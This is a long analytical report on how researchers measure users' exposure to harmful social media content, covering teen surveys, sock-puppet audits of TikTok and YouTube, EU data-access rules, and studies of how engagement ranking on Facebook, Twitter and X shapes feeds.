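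For these harms, even a perfect count of violations in the feed would miss most of what users described. Private messages matter less for hate. Of the respondents who saw it, 31% saw it in Feed or Stories and 31.3% in Search or Explore. These shares overlap because respondents could choose more than one place. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, also surveyed young people in the United States and found that negative experiences were most common in short-video feeds and messages, and that strangers were again the most common perpetrators.

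### Memory and who answers

People often remember an upsetting event as more recent than it was, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. Someone who received an obscene picture three weeks ago may also remember the date correctly but still say yes when asked about the past seven days, because it seems wrong to answer no. Meta's researchers offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" so that such people could report the event accurately. This probably removes some of the exaggeration, though nobody can tell from the survey how much remains. People also forget events, especially minor ones such as one rude comment among hundreds, which lowers the amount of harm they report.

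Differences in who sees and answers a survey can also distort the results. Frequent Instagram users have more chances to see both a survey and a harmful post, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. Researchers can give frequent users less weight because Instagram records their activity, but they have no record of who has a grievance.

The results by age have a further weakness, since Instagram knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who reached the end. People with no recent bad experience got the age question straight after their first five questions. Everyone else had to answer follow-up questions first, so they had more chances to quit. If they did quit more often, the survey's rates for teenagers are too low.

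### Meta's reply

Meta's main answer is that a user's perception of harm is different from a violation of its rules. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the 19% figure for unwanted nudity came from a survey about users' experiences, not a review of posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition in March 2025, according to Claims Journal. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence figures, and said that Meta acts on both.

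Stone's distinction is correct. If 13% of young teenagers receive unwanted advances, it doesn't follow that 13% of messages, or even 13% of the advances, break a rule. Some may be clumsy compliments from classmates, although the large share that came from strangers weakens this explanation. But the distinction is a defence only against the accusation that Meta fails to enforce its rules. Béjar argued instead that the rules miss most of what hurts people, and showing that the reported experiences were within the rules would not rebut that.

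Meta could find out how many of the posts and messages that users report in surveys break its rules by asking respondents to point to the one they had in mind and having reviewers check it. Reviewers could also label a sample of what each respondent saw that week, to learn whether people who reported seeing hate had more of it in their feeds. If most of the reported posts broke the rules, Meta would need better enforcement. If few did, better enforcement would not help much, and Meta would have to change its rules, its ranking or its controls for users. The TRIPS team listed among its goals a way to connect survey answers to specific pieces of content.

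Mosseri's objection is strongest against the exact percentages and weaker against comparisons between randomly chosen groups, because faulty memories and broad definitions should affect both groups about equally. Instagram designed its survey partly to make such comparisons. It asked both ordinary users and a holdout group, which had not received the safety team's changes from the first half of 2021, about issues its teams were working on. Fewer ordinary users reported seeing violent images that bothered them, and fewer reported trouble posting, but more reported worrying about their data. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Instagram could evidently use self-reports to detect which of its changes people had noticed.

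### Surveys from outside the companies

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks American adults about their experiences on many services, so it can compare companies even if they don't publish comparable figures. Its *Social Media Index* (2023) started with 1,965 people from the Understanding America Study, a standing panel chosen to represent the country. In each round, panel members say whether something on each service they use has affected them negatively in the past 28 days, and whether they have seen content they consider "bad for the world". They also say whether they have learned something useful or felt a meaningful connection with others.

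Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that after six survey rounds, the last ending in January 2025, X had the highest share of users who had seen content they thought bad for the world, at 33%. Facebook was second at 25%, and both had held those positions since the start. No service's rate had changed by more than chance could explain. The survey is better at ranking services than at detecting small changes, particularly on services with fewer users. On Nextdoor, an app for neighbourhoods, even a rise of 7.9 percentage points in the share of users who had learned something useful was within the margin of error.

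Some changes were large enough to detect. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that the share of adults with a negative personal experience on any service fell from about a third to 26.75% during the first year. The decline was concentrated on a few services, including Facebook, TikTok and Nextdoor. Partly for this reason, the article rejects the explanation that panel members had learned to answer no to avoid more questions. This is a good argument, since people trying to save time would presumably say no about every service.

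Users can also have negative experiences that a platform shouldn't prevent. For example, many complaints about Nextdoor came from people who had learned of crimes near their homes, information that is unpleasant but may be useful.

The Neely rate of 26.75% covers four weeks and every service a person uses, yet it is about half of Instagram's 51.6%, which covers one week on one app. The two surveys had different respondents, but the questions probably explain much of the difference. The Neely Center asks one general question about each service. Instagram asked five specific questions, which help people remember more, and some of these concerned ads or crashes.

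For teenagers, the best comparison comes from Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*. Between February and December 2025, they surveyed 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 through the Understanding America Study. The study uses a probability sample, in which researchers choose people at random, so the results should represent American teenagers better than those of a poll that anyone can join. The questions covered teenagers' experiences on 20 online services and offline over the past four weeks.

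| Experience in the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

Lee and colleagues also found that 29.6% of the teenagers had experienced harassment and 44.3% had witnessed it, but both figures include harassment offline as well as online. Surveys limited to online harassment can't show whether a teenager who is bullied online would have been bullied anyway, so the offline questions are an improvement.

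With 482 respondents, the figure for unwanted sexual images has a margin of error of at least three percentage points, and figures for the users of a single platform are less certain. Lee and colleagues found no significant link between parental controls and exposure to harm, but with a sample this small they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two of the team, Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, campaign for limits on children's use of social media and describe their essay on the subject as "the case for the prosecution". The survey's random sample gives some protection against their views affecting the results, though the choice of questions could still have introduced bias.

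The results support the pattern in Instagram's survey more than its exact rates. In 2025, 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts or messages, close to the 27.4% and 14.6% among Instagram's youngest users in 2021. Girls were almost twice as likely as boys to say so in both surveys. But the later survey covered a period four times as long and many more services, so it should have found higher rates if the two had measured the same thing in the same way. For unwanted sexual images, its rate was lower than Instagram's 19%. The platforms may have improved in four years, or the Instagram survey may have overstated the problem, but the surveys differ too much in age range and country to tell which.

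Sleep disruption, the most common problem that Lee and colleagues measured, has no equivalent in any prevalence report. Of the teenagers, 51.7% said that technology had disrupted their sleep. Among TikTok users, 42.8% blamed TikTok, and among Instagram users, 28.3% blamed Instagram. By comparison, 11.3% of people who text blamed texting, and 0.6% of email users blamed email.

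## Can outsiders measure what feeds show people?

Outside researchers can record feeds themselves instead of relying on users' memories, as surveys do, or on prevalence figures published by the companies, but they have lost some of their tools. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that in 2023 X ended academics' free access to its API, which lets software collect posts in bulk, and that a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool. Even with such tools, researchers mostly saw what people had posted, not what the recommendation system had shown a particular user. To study the feed itself, they can run fake accounts, collect records that users donate, or ask volunteers to install software that records what they see.

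### Three ways to record a feed

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open new accounts, give each one an age, and decide in advance how it will behave, such as watching every video for 20 seconds. They record and label what the platform recommends. They can change one thing, such as the stated age, and keep everything else the same. If enough accounts of each kind run at the same time, a difference between their feeds is probably due to that change. The method's weakness is that no real people use the accounts.

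Data donation uses records from real users. European privacy law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and large platforms offer it as a download. A volunteer requests the file, removes anything private, often with a program the researchers supply, and uploads the rest. The researchers then look up the posts listed in the file and label them. A file may cover months before the study began, when the study could not have influenced what the volunteer did. But the platform decides what the file contains. A list of watched videos may omit posts that the user scrolled past, and some links will lead to posts that are no longer available. Posts that have disappeared are more likely than others to have broken a rule, so a donated history can make a feed seem less harmful than it was.

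Volunteers can install a browser extension, a small program that reads their feed as it loads and saves the text, author and position of each post, and sometimes how long the post stayed on the screen. It can capture even posts that the volunteer ignored. Researchers can also survey the volunteers and compare their answers with their feeds. Some extensions also reorder the feed, so researchers can run experiments. However, most extensions work only in desktop browsers and miss what people see in phone apps. They tend to break when a platform redesigns its pages, and they collect posts by the volunteers' friends, who never agreed to take part.

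Researchers can use data donation and browser extensions to establish what a particular group of people saw, but not easily why, because each person's feed reflects years of their own choices. The volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but not for whatever makes some people willing to share their feeds.

### Accounts aged 13 and 18

Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, used sock puppet accounts to compare what TikTok, YouTube and Instagram recommend to children and adults. They opened 20 accounts, half with a stated age of 13 and half with a stated age of 18. Some scrolled passively through 300 short videos, watching each for about 20 seconds without liking or following anything. Others, on TikTok and YouTube only, also watched 300 videos but searched for everyday words such as "football" after the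 first 100 and riskier ones such as "fasting" after 200. There were two accounts for each combination of platform, age and behaviour.

| Accounts | Videos labelled harmful, age 13 | Videos labelled harmful, age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, passive | 15.00% | 8.17% |
| Instagram, passive | 14.17% | 8.17% |
| TikTok, passive | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.00% | 8.33% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.83% | 4.67% |

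The younger accounts had the higher rate in four of the five comparisons. But the team defined "harmful" broadly, merging the three platforms' rules into one list that runs from violence to spam. They graded each harmful video as low, medium or high severity. Nearly all the harmful videos shown to the younger passive accounts on YouTube were low severity, and none were high. The low grade included stand-up comedians joking about politics and parodies of controversial podcasters.

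The number of accounts is a bigger problem. The abstract mentions 3,000 videos, but two accounts watching 300 each makes 600 for every cell of the table, and the percentages fit that number (8.17% is 49 out of 600). If all 600 videos were independent draws, the YouTube gap of 6.8 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But an account's recommendations depend on what it has already watched, so its videos tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such resemblance reduces the effective size of a sample:

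Design effect = 1 + (videos per account − 1) × correlation between videos in the same account

With a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.02, or about 7. The 600 videos then give about as much information as 86 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 9.5 points, which is larger than the gap. The true correlation could be lower or higher, and two accounts per group are too few to estimate it.

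Another of the team's results suggests that accounts differ by chance. The accounts that later made searches spent their first 100 videos scrolling passively, just as the passive accounts did. In that stretch, the harmful share on YouTube was 7% for both ages. At a rate of 15%, the two younger accounts would have been shown about 30 harmful videos in their combined 200, but they were shown 14. The passive accounts' feeds may have become worse later in the session, or accounts with the same age and behaviour may have received different feeds.

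The labelling adds more uncertainty. Four researchers each managed a separate set of accounts. If they also labelled the videos from their own accounts, a strict labeller could make one feed look worse than another. A second person reviewed a video only if the first had flagged it, and further reviewers settled disagreements. This removes false alarms but can't recover harmful videos that the first labeller missed. Eltaher and colleagues describe the procedure in detail but don't report how often the labellers agreed. They note that all the labellers were adults, who may misjudge what upsets a 13-year-old.

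The YouTube results also depend on the parental supervision setting. YouTube asked for a parent to supervise the younger accounts, and the team chose the least restrictive option to imitate a child whose parents pay little attention. This is a realistic case, but the 15% figure does not apply to children with stricter settings.

### TikTok after a search about depression

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran a larger audit of a narrower subject. They opened 30 new TikTok accounts and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for support, such as "depression help". After that, each account scrolled through about 40 recommended videos a day. The audit collected 8,727 videos.

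GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, took about seven seconds to classify each video as about mental health or not. Ten "engaged" accounts then watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped everything else. Ten "avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and ten passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked or followed anything.

| Behaviour | Share of videos about mental health |
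|---|---|
| Engaged | about 45% |
| Passive | 16–20% |
| Avoidant | 11–13% |

All the groups saw similar shares of mental health videos on the first day. The share fell sharply on the second day for the avoidant and passive accounts, while the engaged accounts' share rose for several days before levelling off. The wording of the first search barely affected how many mental health videos an account got, but it did affect which ones. Among the engaged accounts, those that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress saw the opposite. Some of the potentially harmful videos concerned suicide or self-harm, but larger shares encouraged people to diagnose themselves or told them to cheer up instead of getting treatment.

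The gap between engaged and avoidant accounts is convincing because it is more than 30 percentage points, is based on ten accounts of each kind, and appeared only after the accounts began to behave differently. Watching mental health videos for longer evidently leads the feed to show more of them.

The lower figures are less reliable because the model wrongly flags some videos. Jamie and colleagues had one person label 100 random videos and compared the results with the model's. The model caught every video the person considered relevant to mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were relevant. Those percentages would fit a sample in which the model flagged 19 videos, 7 of them wrongly. It would then have wrongly flagged 7 of the 88 irrelevant videos, or 8%. With that error rate, the formula that corrects prevalence for reviewers' mistakes reduces 45% to about 40%, but 12% to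 about 4%.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search for mental health content on TikTok has a lasting effect on an account's feed, even if the account avoids the subject. But much of the mental health content that remained in the avoiding accounts' feeds may have been mislabelled. The audit also had no accounts that never searched, so it can't rule out that TikTok shows every new user the same small amount of this content.

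The model was worse at recognising potentially harmful videos. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged videos that were truly harmful with the share of harmful videos it found, was 65%. Because there was only one human labeller, it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. Jamie and colleagues argue that moderate errors should affect all conditions about equally, so the comparisons still hold. That is reasonable for a gap as wide as 45% against 12%. The argument is weaker for their finding that harmful videos never disappeared from any group's feeds, because false flags alone would keep the count above zero.

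### From an audit account to a population

The 45% figure comes from accounts that watched every mental health video for half a minute and skipped everything else for a week. To turn such results into a rate for all users, researchers would also need to know how many people behave in each way, which an audit does not measure. If 5% of views went to people who behave like the engaged accounts and the rest to people who behave like the avoidant ones, about 14% of all views would be of mental health videos. If the views were split evenly, the figure would be about 28%.

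For the same reason, the 8.17% that Eltaher and colleagues found for adult accounts on YouTube doesn't disprove YouTube's own violative view rate, which was about a hundredth as high in late 2024. Unlike YouTube's rate, the audit's figure comes from only two new accounts watching short videos, and it includes mild material that YouTube may well allow.

Platforms object that sock puppets don't behave like people. TikTok made this objection in 2022, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that its test accounts had been shown suicide-related videos within minutes. Jamie and colleagues partly concede the point, since their accounts had to spend seven seconds on each video before deciding whether to skip it. New accounts are also unusual because the platform has little history on which to base recommendations. The objection is a good reason not to treat an audit's percentages as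 typical, but it matters less for comparisons. If two sets of accounts behave in the same artificial way and differ only in their stated age, the artificial behaviour can't by itself explain why one set sees more harm. A platform that doubts such a result has the records to publish the same comparison for real users aged 13 and 18.

Fake accounts may also break a platform's terms of use. Eltaher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the harm to the company is minimal, the public benefit is large, and permission for such a study would be hard to get. A platform may close the accounts during a study, and Jamie and colleagues lost one to a suspension partway through the week.

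Audit results also go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues (2025), cited by Eltaher and colleagues, found that TikTok audits are often hard to reproduce because the algorithm, the interface and the popular subjects change so quickly. Results on age already conflict. In an audit by Xue and colleagues (2025), cited by Jamie and colleagues, TikTok showed harmful content to accounts registered as under 18 at nearly the same rate as to adult accounts. Running the same script on many accounts every month could settle the conflict, which a single audit with two accounts per group can't do.

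### What X's code reveals

If a platform publishes its feed's code, researchers can also read it to study the feed. The code and weights that X has published show how much each predicted action counts in ranking posts. An audit would need very many accounts to work this out.

The release leaves out the prediction model's trained parameters (the numbers it has learned from users' past behaviour) and the data about users and posts that go into it. Without these, outsiders know how X combines its predictions but not the predictions themselves. The weights reported in August were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. With those weights, the dog photo from the earlier example scores 0.10 if it has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The parking argument scores 0.17 if its chances are 4% and 3%, before any penalty for predicted reports.

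| Predicted chance of a report | Score of the argument | Shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.123 | Argument |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.053 | Dog photo |

The order of posts depends on a tiny probability that isn't in the code, so reading the code can't establish whether X favours quarrels or how many people see them. Outsiders also have no direct way to confirm that X runs the published version. They could still test parts of it by working out from the code how a feed should change when an account mutes an author, then using sock puppet accounts to check whether it does.

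### Asking for the platforms' own data

The most direct way to find out what users see is to get the platforms' records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to request these records from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Their research must be about systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

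*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. For publicly accessible data, such as a searchable library of public posts, they apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). For other data, they apply under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the law. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, notes that this second route can give access to personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. With a random sample of teenagers' histories, researchers could apply their own definition of harm to what the teenagers saw and measure how unevenly harmful content was spread among them, which neither an audit nor a prevalence report can do.

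Applicants under Article 40(4) must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need the specific data and time period they request. They must commit to making their results public free of charge. They do not have to be based in the EU. Applicants may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is the Irish regulator.

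Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes their team's failed application for data to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, and for non-public data including reported content and internal enforcement guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

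The application fell short on five of seven points. The applicants worked full-time at universities but failed to prove it, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. The regulator also wanted more information about their commercial independence, their data security, why they needed the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who applied before regulators had issued much guidance, accept much of the blame. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

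Platforms objected to the access rules, arguing that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, replied that the same platforms regularly sell this data to customers, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The data is sensitive, since a viewing history can reveal someone's health or politics, but the security requirements exist to address that risk.

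Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data.

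Researchers have had somewhat more success with public data, although application procedures differ widely between platforms and some platforms are slow to reply. Platforms also dispute which data counts as public. The Commission has opened several proceedings over the duty to give researchers access to public data, and has fined X. Even full access to public posts would not show researchers who saw them, and personal feeds are not public data.

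## Does ranking by engagement raise exposure to harmful content?

Engagement ranking raises exposure to harmful posts if they draw more clicks, comments and shares than the posts they compete with. A value model adds the same points for a comment whether it was written in disgust or delight, so a system trained on comments will find posts that produce either. This doesn't have to conflict with what users want, since someone who loves horror films may be glad, even on reflection, to see gory clips. But if many of the reactions to harmful posts come from people who would rather not have seen them, the feed will show users more of these posts than they would choose.

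Researchers usually test this by comparing engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. This comparison is awkward because switching to a chronological feed removes a platform's demotions as well as its predictions of engagement.

### Impulse and judgement

Platforms can misjudge what users want when they infer it from what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest would prefer the host to take it away.

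In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post, the impulsive self moves on to the next one with probability p, whatever the considered self thinks. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post while it is interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. With every post it also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

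A visit therefore has two parts. The user is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts, each with a net value of v − W. Impulse then keeps the user scrolling for an average of p/(1 − p) more posts, which cost W each and give nothing back:

Posts seen per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second result would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that interest lasts for ten posts on average:

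| Feed | p | Posts seen per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Very strong pull | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| No pull, but interest lasts for 14 posts | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of 14 posts, but one visit is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero value. In the example, this happens when p is 5/6 and the user sees 15 posts. Engagement rises until p reaches that point, but the user gives up the platform if p is any higher, a danger that a short A/B test could easily miss.

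More tempting posts can also be more valuable. When they are, engagement is a good guide to value up to a point. Beyond that point, visits keep getting longer but their value falls.

The model assumes a platform that wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. But it concerns time that users regret, not harmful content as such, and it leaves out harm to other people, such as the person a cruel post is about. It also doesn't show whether harmful posts are the ones that appeal to impulse. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that hostility towards political opponents was associated with higher engagement, but their data are correlational and don't show how much the platforms' ranking contributed.

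### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, especially friends and family. It argued that these were better for people's wellbeing than passively watching videos or reading articles. The Wall Street Journal, which obtained internal documents from the former employee Frances Haugen, reported in 2021 that Facebook had also worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

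*What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the weights that the Journal found:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Suppose any comment counts as significant. Before the multiplier, the dog photo from the earlier example, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, would score 0.40. The argument about parking, with chances of 4% and 3%, would score 0.94.

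The formula gave extra weight to comments and reshares, whether people were having a friendly conversation or quarrelling. This made divisive posts more prominent, which evidently surprised the company.

The angry reaction had a similar effect. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reported that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. A year later, *How Facebook Fills the Feed* says, internal research found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain low-quality news, toxic political material, or misinformation about politics, health and vaccines.

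Facebook demoted some of this material, but its formula put no upper limit on a post's score. A post demoted from 2,000 points to 1,000, for example, would still rank above one with 900. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote in the documents, as quoted by Nieman Lab (2021).

Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and counted "love" and "sad" as two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes this to evidence that users disliked seeing angry reactions, not to concern about the effects on society. According to Nieman Lab, the company's data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected.

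The Journal reported that in spring 2020 Facebook removed a boost for civic and health posts that it predicted long chains of users would reshare. Tests had found that this reduced the spread of false content. But Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other subjects if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, the measure the 2018 formula was designed to raise.

Facebook told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed, and that a ranking change was not their source. It also said it was still working to identify content that gave people bad experiences and to show less of it. The first point is a fair response to the charge that Facebook divided America, but not to the narrower charge that the weights put more harmful posts in people's feeds. The company's own findings on the angry reaction support that narrower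 charge. However, those findings concern a single weight, and Facebook still ranked posts by engagement after it removed the angry reaction, so they can't show what would happen without engagement ranking.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed and asked people what they wanted to see. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, and the team collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

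The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed:

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
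| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The effects on partisanship and hostility are smaller but still unlikely to be due to chance. The results were similar when GPT-4, an AI model, labelled the same tweets, so the findings don't depend only on how participants interpreted those tweets.

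The last two rows help to explain the others. Participants wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones and only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which suggests that the ranking was not simply giving people the angry posts they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this combination of longer visits and less welcome posts when a feed appeals to impulse.

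Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person by choosing the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had collected. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents. People's stated wishes may therefore predict what will upset them better than their clicks do, but they are a poor guide to what is unfair to others. The result is also limited by the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could search a larger pool for civil posts by opponents.

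The study recorded each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. These limitations don't explain why the ranked tweets were angrier, but the size of the difference may not be the same for all users.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the actions that might produce such a gap. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 American users of X and labelled the values expressed in the posts, such as tradition or caring for others. They then compared these with the values users said they held, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

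The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with users' own values, at 0.30 on average. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

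Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies did not follow this pattern. Among Democrats, the correlation between replying to a post and its fit with their values was slightly negative. People often reply to object. X has at times given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and the ratio was ten in the weights reported in August 2026. A user who argues with a post could then receive more posts like it and argue with those too.

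The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement in the study, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions that the team analysed. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that testing the explanation would require an experiment. A post that conflicts with someone's values is also not necessarily harmful, and seeing some disagreement may be good for people.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

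The largest test of a chronological feed took place during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta randomly assigned consenting adults to a chronological feed or the usual ranked feed from 24 September to 23 December. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform studied. They joined by accepting invitations at the top of their feeds, and they were heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed on Facebook spent 73% more time there than the average American user.

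The research team's summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), gives these results:

| Content | Usual share of Facebook feeds | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Political posts | 13.5% | +15.2% |

The chronological feed showed fewer uncivil posts (about 18 per 1,000, down from 32) but more posts from untrustworthy sources (about 44 per 1,000, up from 26). If no post belonged to both groups, the total rose only from 58 to about 62. A company that reported a single figure for harmful content could have concluded that the ranking made almost no difference.

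These percentages are shares of what people saw, and people with chronological feeds saw less. They spent about 21% less time on Facebook than the other group (37% above the national average, compared with 73%). If both groups saw posts at the same speed, the chronological group saw roughly 34% more posts from untrustworthy sources over the three months and 55% fewer uncivil ones. They spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), so the experiment doesn't measure their total exposure across all platforms.

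On Instagram, the chronological feed increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 22.1% and did not reduce uncivil posts, which were already half as common as on Facebook. It did not significantly change polarisation or political knowledge on either platform. That result is about attitudes and doesn't cast doubt on the large changes in what people saw.

### The emergency measures

During the experiment, Facebook introduced 63 temporary changes around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these measures changed the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues had compared with the chronological one, and that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them.

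In a separate Meta dataset of news link views, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. They concluded that the emergency measures might account for much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

By a rough calculation, the measures would explain only part of the difference between ranked and chronological feeds. The calculation assumes that they began on 3 November, reduced untrustworthy content in ranked feeds by 24% for the remaining 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and didn't affect chronological feeds. Without them, ranked feeds would have averaged 3.0% untrustworthy content instead of 2.6%. Chronological feeds would have had about 46% more than ranked feeds, rather than the 69% more in the original result.

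The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing different periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes around the election could have affected it. For example, a surge in election misinformation might have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two reports against them.

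The dispute was still going on in late 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the election project, rejected the charge that such research gave companies control over how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* returned to the emergency measures and argued that leaving them out of the original papers raised basic questions about the data. The critics are right that readers needed to know about these measures. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but readers would not have inferred from this that the system had changed during the study.

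If the measures caused even part of the 24% decline, Facebook could substantially reduce untrustworthy news while still ranking by engagement. Facebook later chose to withdraw the measures.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The 2020 study turned off a ranking system that most participants had used for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning ranking off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers worked without X's cooperation.

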